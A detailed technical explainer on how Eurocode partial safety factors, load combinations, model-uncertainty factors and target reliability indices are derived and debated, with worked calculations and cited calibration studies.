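The Eurocodes replaced national codes, each with its own factors and record of service. A technical committee of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) has been responsible for them since 1990. It first issued 62 trial standards, most between 1992 and 1998, with "boxed" values that a country could replace with its own. The definitive standards followed between 2002 and 2007. Their recommended factors are 1.35 on permanent load (the Eurocode term for dead load), 1.5 on variable load, 1.5 on concrete strength and 1.15 on the strength of reinforcing steel. An ordinary building designed with them should have a reliability index of about 3.8 over 50 years.

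### Four factors merged into two

The full check described in the first section has separate factors for the load (γ_f), the load-effect calculation (γ_Sd), the material (γ_m) and the resistance calculation (γ_Rd). For everyday use, the Eurocodes multiply them in pairs:

γ_F = γ_f × γ_Sd and γ_M = γ_m × γ_Rd

For example, if a permanent load is normally distributed and its mean equals the characteristic value, the fixed sensitivity factor of 0.7 gives γ_f = 1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × V. For a coefficient of variation of 0.10, this is 1.27. Multiplying by a γ_Sd of 1.05 gives 1.33, close to the recommended 1.35. The weight of the structure alone varies less than that of finishes and fittings, and with a coefficient of 0.05 the same calculation gives 1.19.

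A designer cannot tell from the merged factor of 1.35 how much they could reduce it after weighing the finished parts or analysing the structure unusually well.

### Deriving the factors for concrete and reinforcement

The material factors cover errors in dimensions too, such as a reinforcing bar that sits lower in the beam than the drawing shows. The resistance therefore has three sources of scatter, and their squares add:

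V_R = √(V_model² + V_geometry² + V_f²)

V_f is the coefficient of variation of the material strength. The earlier formula for a material factor used a single coefficient of variation throughout. Here the design value depends on V_R, while the characteristic strength depends only on V_f, because a test on a sample contains no error in the dimensions of the beam or in beam theory. For a β of 3.8, the formula becomes

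γ_M = exp(3.04V_R − 1.64V_f)

| | Concrete | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation model | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Geometry | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Material strength | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Total, V_R | 0.166 | 0.069 |
| γ_M from the formula | 1.30 | 1.15 |

This is the recommended factor for reinforcement. Concrete is usually weaker in the finished structure than in test specimens, so an allowance of 1.15 raises its factor from 1.30 to 1.5. The commentary on Eurocode 2, the concrete code, derives both factors from the same coefficients.

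British engineers had already put 1.5 and 1.15 into CP 110 in 1972, and the coefficients in the table are round numbers, so the calculation probably justifies inherited values rather than producing new ones. This makes the agreement less impressive, but the calculation still shows that the old values are compatible with plausible scatter and a β of 3.8.

Later statistics lead to nearly the same total factors as the table but divide the uncertainty quite differently. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, assumed a coefficient of variation of 0.10 for concrete strength and 0.14 for the calculation of a member in compression. With their figures, the same method gives a factor of about 1.49 for concrete, without any separate allowance for the finished structure, and 1.16 for reinforcement in a beam.

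The division matters when someone wants to reduce a factor. Scatter in the steel itself would justify a factor of only about 1.06 for reinforcement, and most of the 1.15 comes from uncertainty in the position of the bars and in the calculation. Perfectly uniform steel would therefore increase the design strength by only about 4%. The formula would give a higher factor, 1.19, because the characteristic strength would rise to the average.

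Placing the bars more accurately reduces the partial factors more. The Institution of Structural Engineers explains that tighter control of dimensions can lower the factor for reinforcement to 1.10. If the coefficient of variation of the concrete strength is also no more than 10%, the factor for concrete can fall to 1.4. The formula gives 1.10 and 1.38 when the geometric scatter is half the value in the table, so these reductions are about the right size. They require a quality system that records the measurements, because the designer assumes this accuracy before the builder has achieved it.

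Besides saving work, merging the sources by adding the squares of their coefficients of variation avoids an excessive factor. If the code writers had calculated a separate concrete factor for each source, using the full 3.04 every time, the three would have multiplied to 1.67 instead of 1.30. This would be like assuming weak concrete, misplaced steel and an optimistic formula all in the same beam.

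### Three ways to combine permanent and variable load

EN 1990, the Eurocode that sets out the basis of design, offers three formulas for combining loads in a strength check, and each country chooses among them. For a permanent load G and one variable load Q, with the recommended factors, they are:

- Formula 8.12: 1.35G + 1.5Q
- Formula 8.13: the larger of 1.35G + 1.5ψ0Q and 0.85 × 1.35G + 1.5Q
- Formula 8.14: the larger of 1.35G and 0.85 × 1.35G + 1.5Q

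The numbers come from the 2023 edition. ψ0 is the usual reduction for a companion load. The factor of 0.85, called ξ in the code, reduces the factor on permanent load to about 1.15 when the variable load has its full factor, because the two loads are unlikely to both be extreme in the same structure.

The choice affects some members more than others. The table assumes a permanent load of 100 kN and an office floor load, for which ψ0 is 0.7.

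| Variable load (kN) | 8.12 (kN) | 8.13 (kN) | 8.14 (kN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 165 | 156 | 145 |
| 100 | 285 | 265 | 265 |
| 200 | 435 | 415 | 415 |

Formula 8.14 saves most, 12%, on the member that carries mostly permanent load. Its first line leaves out the variable load altogether.

### A test on 810 designs

Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen tested whether any of the three formulas reaches the target. They wrote 810 design equations covering nine combinations of material and failure mode; loads from wind, snow and occupants; and many ratios of variable to permanent load. For each equation, they calculated the smallest member that passes the check and then its β. They weighted the results by how common each kind of member is, giving concrete beams 40% of the total weight and timber beams less than 2%.

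| | 8.12 | 8.13 | 8.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average β, 50 years | 3.74 | 3.51 | 3.48 |
| Failure probability at that β | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Standard deviation of β | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Formula 8.12 comes closest on average to the target reliability index of 3.8, but its results vary most, from 2.4 to 4.5. These values correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 300,000. Formula 8.14 has the lowest average and the most even reliability across load ratios, because it reduces the safety margin of members that have more than they need.

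An average β also overstates a code's safety, because the weakest designs account for most of the expected failures. If β were normally distributed with the average and scatter found for Formula 8.12, the average failure probability would be about 1 in 3,000, nearly four times the probability at the average β. For Formula 8.14, it would be about 1 in 1,800. Formula 8.14's more even reliability narrows the gap between the two formulas, but its average failure probability would still be higher.

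Köhler and colleagues caution against giving the absolute values too much weight, because every β depends on assumed distributions. They add that countries have used all three formulas for roughly 20 years with no reported increase in failure rates as a result. This is evidence only against large errors. Among 100,000 members that just pass the check, the average indices for Formulas 8.12 and 8.14 correspond to about 9 and 25 failures in 50 years, respectively. Real members are often stronger than the check requires, and gross errors cause most collapses, so such a difference would hardly show in the service record.

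The spread in the indices is a more robust finding than their averages. An error in an assumed distribution tends to shift many of the indices together, but only an unlikely combination of errors would eliminate a spread from 2.4 to 4.5. *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design*, another study of many materials and load ratios, likewise proposes changes that would make reliability more uniform.

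### Separate factors for wind, snow and occupants

Eurocode designers multiply wind, snow and imposed (live) loads by the same factor of 1.5, although the uncertainties in these loads differ. Köhler and colleagues kept the material factors unchanged and searched for the load factors that minimised the weighted sum of squared deviations of the reliability index β from its target. Their values, which they call preliminary, were 1.19 for permanent load, 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for imposed load. These factors reduced the standard deviation of β from 0.46 to 0.24, and most of the remaining variation was between materials.

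Snow is only slightly more variable than the other loads, so variability alone does not explain its large factor. In their data, the greatest load in 50 years has a coefficient of variation of about 0.33 for snow, 0.30 for wind and 0.28 for imposed load, including errors in the load model. The loads differ more in how high the characteristic value is set. The characteristic snow load is about equal to the average 50-year maximum, whereas the characteristic imposed load is 35% above it. The next table expresses the design loads as multiples of the average 50-year maximum.

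| Load | Characteristic load | Design load with a factor of 1.5 | Recalibrated factor | Design load with recalibrated factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 1.12 | 1.68 | 1.94 | 2.17 |
| Snow | 1.01 | 1.52 | 2.35 | 2.38 |
| Imposed | 1.35 | 2.03 | 1.60 | 2.16 |

A uniform factor of 1.5 therefore gives unequal margins in the three cases, which become nearly equal when each case has its own factor. Raising the characteristic snow load would have had much the same effect as raising its factor.

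The heavy roof from the first section carries 3 kN/m² of permanent load and 1 kN/m² of snow. Its design load under Formula 8.12 is 5.55 kN/m², which the recalibrated factors would raise by 7%. They would raise the design load of the light roof, which has 0.5 kN/m² of permanent load, by 35%. A heavy floor with the same permanent load as the heavy roof, and 1 kN/m² from people instead of snow, would need 7% less strength than now.

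*Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, 2024), published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), makes the case for keeping the factors unchanged. It reports almost the same optimised values, and a simpler alternative with 1.20 on permanent load and 1.75 on every variable load. The alternative would raise the design load of the light roof by 8% and lower that of the heavy roof by 4%. Formichi (2025), in *The Second Generation Eurocodes*, quotes the report's conclusion that 1.35 and 1.50 reach the target on average "with sufficient accuracy" and are an acceptable compromise. He also quotes three reasons for caution: the theoretical basis is open to question, the record of existing structures shows no urgent need, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching.

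The first reason is the most serious, but distributions too doubtful to justify a factor of 2.35 on snow also can't confirm that 1.5 is enough. The second reason relies on the service record, which, as already described, can't detect moderate differences. A committee may still sensibly refuse to make light roofs a third stronger based on a calculation whose inputs, including the characteristic load itself, are in dispute.

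### Hidden safety

A design can have safety margins beyond those its partial factors provide, which engineers call hidden safety. These margins come from cautious assumptions elsewhere in the design procedure, such as a formula that usually underestimates strength or a load map with somewhat high values.

Structural steel, for example, has a margin in its resistance even though its partial factor for yield is 1.00. The characteristic yield stress in the 810-case study is only 83% of the average, and about one sample in 10,000 would fall below it, compared with one in 20 for most other materials. The average beam is also 15% stronger than the formula predicts. Together these make the average bending strength about 1.39 times the design strength.

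Teichgräber points out that hidden safety becomes a problem when engineers replace a standard model with a more advanced one. The advanced model has less scatter, which makes the structure safer, but it may also remove a cautious bias, which makes the structure less safe.

Wind-tunnel tests can lead to a more or less reliable structure, as a hypothetical example shows. A designer makes the mean resistance of a member twice the wind effect predicted by the standard model. The model overestimates the average wind effect by 20%, and the actual effect has a coefficient of variation of 0.30. With a coefficient of variation of 0.13 for the resistance, the logarithmic formula gives a β of 2.68. Wind-tunnel tests then remove the bias, and the designer resizes the member for twice the lower wind effect. If the tests also reduce the wind effect's coefficient of variation to 0.20, β rises to 2.91. If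 they reduce it only to 0.25, β falls to 2.46.

The remedy is to adjust the partial factor when the model changes. Teichgräber worked this out in case studies of the Eurocode models for wind and road traffic. The adjustment depends on how large the hidden margin was, which is difficult to determine because nobody deliberately included it as a safety factor.

The same problem arises when researchers recalibrate only the partial factors. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, found that the wind and snow maps of several European countries overestimate loads. When they accounted for this bias, the recommended factors met the Eurocode targets. Ignoring it made higher factors appear necessary, but they consider that increase unjustified and wasteful of material.

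This objection applies to the 810-case study. Köhler and colleagues set the characteristic wind and snow loads at the level with a 2% chance of being exceeded in a year, calculated from the same distributions that they used for the actual loads. The study therefore doesn't account for maps with values above that level, and in countries that use such maps, real buildings are safer than it implies.

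The added safety depends on the size of the bias. For a factor of 1.5 to produce the same design load as the recalibrated factors, a map would have to overstate wind by 29% and snow by 57%. The higher factor on permanent load makes up some of the difference in heavy structures, but not much in a light roof. Biases this large are possible in some places but unlikely across most of a continent, so hidden safety probably explains part of the shortfall under snow and wind, but there is still a case for separate factors.

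When part of the safety margin lies outside the partial factors, people other than the code writers may control it. Suppose a weather service uses better data to correct a 20% overestimate in its snow map. The design snow load would fall by a sixth, but the service would have no reason to think it had lowered the safety of every new roof. Formichi and colleagues sensibly conclude that countries should prepare their maps in a consistent way, with the calibration in mind. American engineers did this for wind in 2010, when they changed the map and the load factor together.

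Both camps appeal to sustainability. Köhler and colleagues argue that the uneven reliability wastes material and is a major obstacle to sustainable building, while Formichi and colleagues warn that higher factors would use more material. By Teichgräber's figures, the European Union's building sector uses 1.2 to 1.4 billion tonnes of material a year, about 3 tonnes per inhabitant. The two positions are partly compatible, because heavy concrete members could become lighter under the recalibrated factors whatever the maps contain, and only the increases for wind and snow depend on the disputed bias.

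### What the 2023 edition changed

The second generation of EN 1990 appeared in 2023 and kept the recommended partial factors of 1.35 and 1.5. Formichi chairs the CEN subcommittee responsible for the standard, so he has an interest in defending that decision, but he also presents the optimised alternatives openly. The new edition covers foundations and other geotechnical structures, extends the consequence classes, and gives countries more guidance on setting reliability targets. It also states that its factors do not allow for gross human errors, and it gives separate guidance on checking and inspection to address them.

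One revision clarifies where to apply the merged factor γ_F. For most structures, the designer multiplies the loads. For cables, ropes and membranes, the designer multiplies the load effects instead when that is more cautious. If the tension in a membrane grows with the square root of the load, multiplying the load by 1.5 raises the tension by only 22%, while multiplying the tension itself raises it by 50%. Formichi notes that applying factors to the loads can be unsafe in such cases, but that always taking the worse of the two results is uneconomic. Teichgräber also questions taking the worse result.

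The 2023 edition retains the single-source principle, a simplification from 2002 that lets the designer apply one factor to the whole self-weight of a structure, even where part of that weight counteracts the rest. For example, if a beam has an overhang 0.6 times as long as its main span, the weight of the overhang reduces the bending moment in the middle of the span. Multiplying both parts of the weight by 1.35 gives a moment there of 0.047wL², where w is the beam's weight per metre and L is the main span. Applying 1.35 to the span and 1.00 to the overhang gives 0.079wL², which is 68% more. If the beam also carries a variable load half as large as its weight, the difference falls to 21%. Formichi warns that applying the principle requires engineering judgement and can be unsafe in particular cases.

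The principle does not apply where a structure might tip over or float. For tipping, the old code multiplied helpful weight by 0.90 and harmful weight by 1.10. The new code uses about 1.15 and 1.35, with a second check to cover cases where these are too lenient. The result depends on the ratio between the factors, and helpful weight still counts for 15% less than harmful weight, although Formichi acknowledges that a factor above 1 on a helpful load looks wrong.

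Formichi's example is a 5-metre beam with an overhang of about 3.5 metres, whose far end needs an anchor if the variable load is large enough to lift it. The old factors required an anchor once the variable load exceeded 0.47 times the self-weight, and the limit is now 0.63. If all weights are exactly as calculated, the beam tips at a ratio of 1.0, so a beam allowed to go without an anchor can now take at least 1.6 times the characteristic variable load before tipping, down from at least 2.1 times. In return, the new rules remove inconsistencies between the old checks for equilibrium and for the strength of the anchor. Formichi adds that nobody had calibrated the old factors of 0.90 and 1.10 in the same way as the others. That is a good reason to replace them, but it doesn't show that the smaller margin is sufficient.

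### National choices and the timetable to 2028

Countries can still decide most of what determines the level of safety. In BSI's text of the 2026 edition, the clauses open to national choice include those on structural reliability, the combination of loads and the partial factors for strength checks. For towers, masts and chimneys, the draft text of CEN's *Eurocode* (2026) makes Formula 8.12 the default but allows countries to choose 8.13 or 8.14 instead.

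The JRC calculated reliability indices for members designed with the values that individual countries had chosen under the first generation of Eurocodes. At a typical load ratio, the indices ranged from 2.9 for a composite steel and concrete slab in Latvia to 6.8 for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom. National choices explain only part of this gap, because the two members also differ in material. The JRC considered the general level of reliability good, partly because a whole structure is normally more reliable than one of its members.

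CEN approved the first amendment to the 2023 edition on 28 December 2025 and published it in March 2026. The amendment added rules for coastal structures, towers, silos, tanks and crane supports, and ψ factors for new categories of imposed load. It also renamed the standard as Part 1, for new structures, so that a Part 2 could cover existing ones. Countries must adopt the amended text by September 2027 and withdraw conflicting standards by March 2028. In the United Kingdom, the first generation remains applicable until 30 March 2028, unless an authority or a project specification requires otherwise.

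Until then, designers will have both generations available. BSI permits them to use parts of the new suite with the old, but only with care and if the result is at least as reliable as the old suite requires. Care is needed because a safety margin may have moved from a factor in one document to a characteristic value in another, so a designer who mixes the two generations could omit the margin or count it twice.

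On 21 August 2026 the German standards body, DIN, published *Eurocode* (2026), a draft of a second amendment to the text. It would change the clause on partial factors and the application rules, and add an annex on design with numerical methods. The public can comment through DIN until 21 October 2026.

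## Factors for errors in the calculation model

Even if an engineer knew the exact strength and dimensions of a beam, the code's formula would not give the exact load at which the beam fails. Every formula simplifies, and some are little more than curves that researchers fitted to test results. Engineers call the resulting error model uncertainty and describe it with the ratio

θ = measured resistance ÷ calculated resistance

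If a beam carries 115 kN and the formula predicts 100 kN, θ is 1.15. Over many tests, the average of θ is the formula's bias, and its coefficient of variation shows how consistent the formula is. A bias above 1 means the formula is conservative on average.

### Measuring the error

*Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) compares two codes with the same 20 tests of concrete slab strips at the University of Toronto. The tests concerned shear failure, in which a diagonal crack splits the member. For the Canadian code, θ averaged 1.08 with a coefficient of variation of 0.087. For the 2014 American code, it averaged 0.82 with a coefficient of variation of 0.29. Because the tests were the same, the difference comes from the formulas.

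*Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete* (Feiri, Lux and colleagues, 2026) sets out step by step the standard EN 1990 procedure for larger databases. The engineer plots measured against calculated resistance and fits a straight line through the origin. The slope of this line is the bias. Dividing each measured value by the corresponding value on the line gives the individual errors. The standard deviation of the errors' logarithms is close to their coefficient of variation.

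The estimated bias and scatter of a calculation model depend on which tests are in the database. The International Federation for Structural Concrete (fib) publishes a Model Code that serves as a basis for later codes. *Probabilistic Models for Resistance Variables in fib Model Code 2020* (Sýkora, Botte et al., 2022) gives a bias of 1.09 and a coefficient of variation of 0.045 for reinforced concrete in bending, based on tests with calculated strains of about 1 to 1.5%. Both values tend to rise with the strain, so tests on beams with higher strains would have made the same formula look more conservative and less consistent.

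Test scatter also inflates the apparent error of the formula, because laboratories measure loads and concrete strengths imperfectly. For short columns, researchers reduced the coefficient of variation from 0.087 to 0.07 by subtracting the square of typical test scatter, about 0.05, from the square of the raw value. Without this correction, a code would allow for some of the variation in concrete twice, once in the material and once in the formula. If the scatter in these tests was smaller than the typical value, however, the correction understates the formula's error.

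Extrapolation can cause much larger errors. Nine of the Toronto strips had no stirrups (bars that cross the diagonal cracks and hold them together) and an effective depth of 450 mm or less. Effective depth is the distance from the compressed face to the centre of the main reinforcement. For these nine, the American formula has a bias of 0.99 and a coefficient of variation of 0.11, which seem acceptable. For the six deeper strips without stirrups, θ averages 0.52. The deepest has a θ of 0.38, more than five standard deviations below the average of the shallow strips, so an engineer would not have expected it from their statistics.

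The American shear formula dates from the early 1960s, when the specimens in the database had an average effective depth of 340 mm. Even now, only 4% of shear tests use specimens deeper than 1 m. Builders have cast much thicker slabs, such as the 5.4-metre foundation of the Wilshire Grand tower in Los Angeles, although its designers allowed for the size effect.

### From bias and scatter to a factor

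The actual resistance is the calculated one multiplied by θ. If θ is lognormal with mean μ and a small coefficient of variation V, its design value is approximately

θ_d = μ × exp(−αβV)

Dividing the calculated resistance by γ_Rd must have the same effect as multiplying it by θ_d, so

γ_Rd = 1 ÷ θ_d = exp(αβV) ÷ μ

The formula uses the mean in place of the median, which makes the factor 1 or 2% too low when V is just under 0.2.

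The sensitivity factor α is 0.8 if model error dominates the uncertainty in the resistance, and usually 0.32 (0.4 × 0.8) if model error is secondary. For a β of 3.8, θ falls below its design value in about one member in 850 in the first case and one in nine in the second. The next table applies the formula to the statistics that Köhler and colleagues used in their study of 810 designs.

| Calculation | Bias | V | γ_Rd, α = 0.32 | γ_Rd, α = 0.8 |
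|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel in bending | 1.15 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Aluminium in bending | 1.27 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Concrete in bending | 1.03 | 0.07 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| Masonry | 1.16 | 0.18 | 1.07 | 1.49 |
| Timber in bending | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.13 | 1.36 |
| Concrete in compression | 0.97 | 0.14 | 1.22 | 1.58 |
| Pile foundations | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.28 | 1.84 |

The masonry formula's predictions scatter more than those of the formula for concrete in compression, but it needs a smaller factor because it underestimates strength by 16% on average. At this β, the masonry factor remains the smaller of the two for any sensitivity factor up to 1.

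The choice of sensitivity factor matters more than the difference between the two materials. In Köhler and colleagues' data, the coefficient of variation of strength is 0.16 for masonry and 0.10 for concrete, both lower than the scatter of the formula. Model error is therefore the larger source of uncertainty for both materials, and a sensitivity factor of 0.32 is too low for it. The smaller factor would instead apply to material strength.

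A γ_Rd below 1, as for steel, means the formula is conservative enough to more than offset its scatter. A committee can safely use such a value only for members like those tested.

### Predicting the strength of a very thick slab

Before loading their largest specimen, the Toronto researchers held a contest in which academics and practising engineers predicted its strength. The specimen represented a 250 mm wide strip of a slab 4 m thick, spanned 19 m and weighed 48 tonnes. The load acted off centre. The 12 m on one side of it had no stirrups and the 7 m on the other had roughly the minimum amount, so one specimen provided two tests.

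The side without stirrups failed at a load of 685 kN. The predicted loads in the 66 entries ranged from 250 to 3,773 kN, and half were 1.5 to 5.5 times the actual load. The Canadian rules gave 675 kN, while the American rules of 2014 gave 2,615 kN, or 3.8 times the actual load. The American rules overestimated the shear strength by a smaller factor, 2.6, but the slab needed part of its strength to carry its own weight, so the whole error fell on the additional load it could carry. With α = 0.8, the statistics of the nine shallow strips would have given a γ_Rd of about 1.4.

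A companion specimen 300 mm deep, made of the same concrete, withstood a shear stress 2.8 times as high. Collins and colleagues attribute the difference to crack width. A cracked slab without stirrups carries shear partly through the interlocking rough faces of the crack. Cracks in a thick slab are further apart and wider, so the faces lose contact at a lower stress. Even a few stirrups keep the cracks narrow. After repairs, the side with stirrups carried 2,161 kN, although its shorter length also helped.

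The Canadian prediction was remarkably good, but it does not independently confirm the Canadian rules, because they rest on a theory that Collins helped to develop. The American committee added a size effect to its code in 2019. The new rules predict 394 kN, which is safe but little more than half of the strip's strength.

The University of California, Berkeley, held a similar contest in 2021 for a beam 3.56 m deep, with 59 participants. The winner came within 2.7% of the failure load without stirrups. *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test* (Xu, Dönmez and colleagues, 2023) calls such contests "in essence, a lottery", because the organisers gave participants the compressive strength of the concrete but not its tensile strength or its resistance to crack growth. Its best estimate of the chance of coming that close is 0.9%. If 59 people each had that chance independently, at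 least one would succeed 41% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also simulated the Berkeley beam with three sets of concrete properties that all matched the known compressive strength. The predicted failure loads were 511, 673 and 884 kN, with errors of 3%, 36% and 79%. The set that gave the 3% error has a tensile strength of only 1.34 MPa, and the researchers chose it after the test. They acknowledge that such a fit does not validate their method.

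One accurate prediction is weak evidence for the winner's method. The spread of the entries is more informative, because the participants knew only the compressive strength, as designers often do. However, the participants also chose different formulas, so the spread includes more than the scatter of any single formula.

### Finite-element analysis and the analyst's choices

In a nonlinear finite-element analysis, a computer divides the structure into small elements and tracks cracking, crushing and yielding as the load grows. The method can handle shapes and failures that no simple formula covers. But the analyst has to choose the size and type of the elements, the law for crack growth and many other settings, so θ applies to a particular combination of program, settings and user.

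Cervenka, Cervenka and colleagues report in *Prediction of Shear Failure of Large Beam Based on Fracture Mechanics* that their finite-element entry was the overall winner in Toronto, although Xu and colleagues report that simpler analyses of the beam's cross-section won both contests. The finite-element entry predicted a strength of 745 kN, 9% too high. After the test, the team varied the element size from 50 to 400 mm and tried two types of element. The predicted strength ranged from 603 to 906 kN for the same slab and concrete.

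The team then let the tensile strength and the resistance to crack growth vary randomly from place to place, with a coefficient of variation of 0.2. In 32 simulations, the strength averaged 690 kN and ranged from 544 to 907 kN. The choice of elements therefore changed the result nearly as much as the assumed variation in the concrete. Gino, Castaldo and colleagues likewise link the uncertainty of these analyses to the approximations and choices in the numerical model in *Model Uncertainty in Non-Linear Numerical Analyses of Slender Reinforced Concrete Members*.

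Partial factors are awkward to use in such an analysis. If the analyst enters the design strength of every material, the model has weak concrete and weak steel everywhere at once and may fail differently from the real structure. Bakeer recounts that early studies using this approach produced overly safe structures, and that researchers therefore recommended applying one global factor to the calculated resistance.

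A common method for finding the global factor needs two analyses, one with average material strengths and one with characteristic strengths. If these give 1,000 and 850 kN, and the resistance is lognormal, its coefficient of variation is

V_R = ln(1,000 ÷ 850) ÷ 1.645 = 0.10

The global factor is then exp(0.8 × 3.8 × 0.10), or about 1.35. Both analyses use the same program and settings, so an error that inflates both results by 20% does not change their ratio. The analyst therefore needs a separate factor, γ_Rd, for model error.

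The 2010 edition of the fib Model Code used a γ_Rd of about 1.06 for well-validated numerical models. With no bias and an α of 0.32, this corresponds to a coefficient of variation of only 0.05. That may be reasonable for bending, but it looks much too low for a thick slab in shear, where the choice of elements alone changed the result by about ±20%. A coefficient of variation of 0.15 would require a factor of 1.20, or 1.58 if model error dominated. For complex cases, the 2020 edition assumes more scatter in advanced numerical models than in the simple formulas, and a bias of about 1.

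The factor holds only for the model settings used to measure θ. An analyst who refines the mesh or adjusts the crack law for each new structure is using a different model with an unmeasured error. Bakeer also warns that the two-analysis method assumes a constant sensitivity factor and suits only certain concrete structures. When a masonry wall buckles, for instance, its uncertain stiffness affects both the load effect and the resistance, so a factor on resistance alone does not separate the two.

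### Annex A of the new concrete code

EN 1992-1-1:2023, the second-generation Eurocode for concrete, has an annex for designers who know some of the uncertainties better than usual. Its Annex A gives the material factor as

γ_M = exp(0.8βV_R) ÷ μ_R

This factor has the same form as γ_Rd but covers the whole resistance. V_R is again the combined scatter of the resistance, and μ_R is the product of the biases of the material, the dimensions and the formula, including the ratio of average to characteristic strength. Designers can change any of these figures if they have better knowledge and strict quality control to support the change.

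The code also has a new factor of 1.4 for shear in members without stirrups, where designers previously used the concrete factor of 1.5. The table shows the formula's results for an effective depth of 200 mm, using statistics from Feiri and colleagues for shear and from Sýkora and colleagues for the other two cases.

| | Reinforcement in bending | Concrete in compression | Shear without stirrups |
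|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of the formula | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Coefficient of variation of the formula | 0.045 | 0.07 | 0.107 |
| Coefficient of variation of the resistance, V_R | 0.081 | 0.176 | 0.137 |
| Share of the variance due to the formula | 31% | 16% | 61% |
| Calculated factor | 1.15 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

In bending, the factor falls from 1.15 to 1.04 if measurements on the finished member reduce the scatter of the effective depth to 0.01 and remove its bias. Tighter control of dimensions allows a reduction only to 1.10.

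Shear resistance grows only with the cube root of the concrete strength, so halving the scatter of the strength raises the design resistance by only about 1%. Halving the scatter of the formula's errors would lower the factor to 1.25 and raise the design resistance by 12%.

The annex also reduces the allowance for misplaced bars in deeper members, where an error of a few millimetres matters less. For an effective depth of 1 m, the shear factor falls to 1.32. The annex keeps the same scatter for the formula, which is safe only if the formula is as accurate for thick slabs as for thin ones.

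In January 2026, Feiri and colleagues compared the annex with fuller reliability methods, using two simple numerical examples. In both, the resistance was the product of three normally distributed variables, and the partial factor was 1.60. The German Committee for Structural Concrete funded the work.

| Method | β, example 1 | β, example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annex A | 4.29 | 4.98 |
| Procedure in EN 1990, Annex D | 4.18 | 4.92 |
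| First-order reliability method | 3.66 | 4.62 |
| Simulation | 3.57 | 4.56 |

In the first example, Annex A gives a failure probability of about 1 in 110,000, while the simulation gives 1 in 5,600. Feiri and colleagues conclude that the annex may lead to unsafe designs. They suggest using it for preliminary assessments and using a full probabilistic analysis where accuracy matters.

Most of the gap probably comes from the assumed distributions. For a product of lognormal variables, the Annex D procedure is exact, and Annex A omits only a small term, which lowers β from 4.29 to 4.18. Normal variables lower β further, as they did for the Bureau's steel beam. Sýkora and colleagues assume lognormal distributions for material strength and model error, and normal ones only for dimensions, so the gap should usually be smaller for real members. The criticism still applies, because Annex A does not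 specify any distributions, and its formula suits only resistances that are products of variables with small scatter.

### Counting the same error twice

The merged factor γ_M already covers the error in the formula, so a designer who applies a separate γ_Rd counts that error twice. In shear, multiplying the γ_M of 1.40 by a γ_Rd of 1.26 (bias 1.10, V = 0.107 and α = 0.8) would give 1.76, and the member would be 26% stronger than the target requires.

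Double counting is harder to spot when two sources define model error differently. For concrete in compression, Köhler and colleagues use a bias of 0.97 and a coefficient of variation of 0.14, while Sýkora and colleagues use 1.02 and 0.07. Sýkora and colleagues account separately for the difference between test cylinders and concrete in the finished structure, with a bias of 0.95 and a coefficient of variation of 0.12. Multiplying their two biases gives 0.97, and the square root of the sum of their squared coefficients is 0.14. Köhler and colleagues' figures therefore appear to include the strength of the concrete in place. At α = 0.32, those figures give a factor of 1.22, whereas the factor for the formula alone is 1.07. Combining the 1.22 with a material factor that already allows for the difference between cylinders and the finished structure would count that difference twice.

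Replacing the formula can also remove a hidden safety margin, as the wind-tunnel tests did in the earlier example. The factor of 1.15 for reinforcement relies on a bending formula that underestimates strength by 9% on average. An engineer who switches to an unbiased finite-element analysis would need a factor of 1.20, even before allowing for errors in the new analysis.

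## Target reliability and consequence classes

A committee has to choose the target β before calibration can begin. According to Vrouwenvelder's *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (2023), codes had no formal targets before 1970 and began to include them only after about 1985. The committee can take the target from accepted practice, as the American engineers did in 1980, derive it from a limit on the risk to life, or choose the β that minimizes total cost.

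A target taken from existing practice includes the errors in that practice and gives little help with a building whose collapse would be far worse than usual. The other two methods start from the consequences of failure.

### A limit on the risk to one person

The simplest life-safety rule limits the yearly chance that a structure kills a given person:

P_f × P(death if the structure fails) ≤ limit

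Vrouwenvelder gives the limit as a multiple of 1 in 100,000 a year. The multiple depends on how voluntary the risk is and how much safety costs. For comparison, he puts the yearly risk of death from car travel at 1 in 13,000.

If an occupant has a 10% chance of dying when the building fails, limiting their annual risk of death to 1 in 100,000 allows a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is a one-year β of 3.7. If the chance of dying is only 1%, a β of 3.1 is enough.

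The Dutch standard for existing structures, NEN 8700, uses this limit. De Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars (2023) report in *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts* that the limit leads to a minimum one-year β of 3.4 for structures with medium consequences and 4.0 for those with high consequences. These values imply that the chance of death if the structure fails is about 3% and 30%, respectively. Vrouwenvelder warns that this chance is difficult to assess, and an error of a factor of ten in it changes β by about 0.6.

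The Eurocode target for an ordinary new building is a one-year β of 4.7, which corresponds to a failure probability about 1/260 of that for a β of 3.4. The limit on individual risk therefore rarely determines the target for new buildings. The limit also does not account for the number of people exposed, since a stadium roof and a shed roof can put the same risk on each person beneath them.

### Minimising the expected cost

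The cost method adds what an owner or society pays for a structure to what it can expect to lose:

total cost = C₀ + C₁x + P_f(x) × H

Here x is the amount of added strength, C₁ is its unit price, C₀ is the rest of the construction cost and H is the loss if the structure fails. Each added unit of strength raises the construction cost by the same amount but reduces the expected loss by less than the unit before. The total is lowest where spending one more euro on strength reduces the expected loss by one euro.

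Vrouwenvelder simplifies the calculation by assuming that the yearly failure probability falls exponentially, as exp(−x ÷ a), and by counting the losses over n years. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives

best yearly P_f = aC₁ ÷ (nH)

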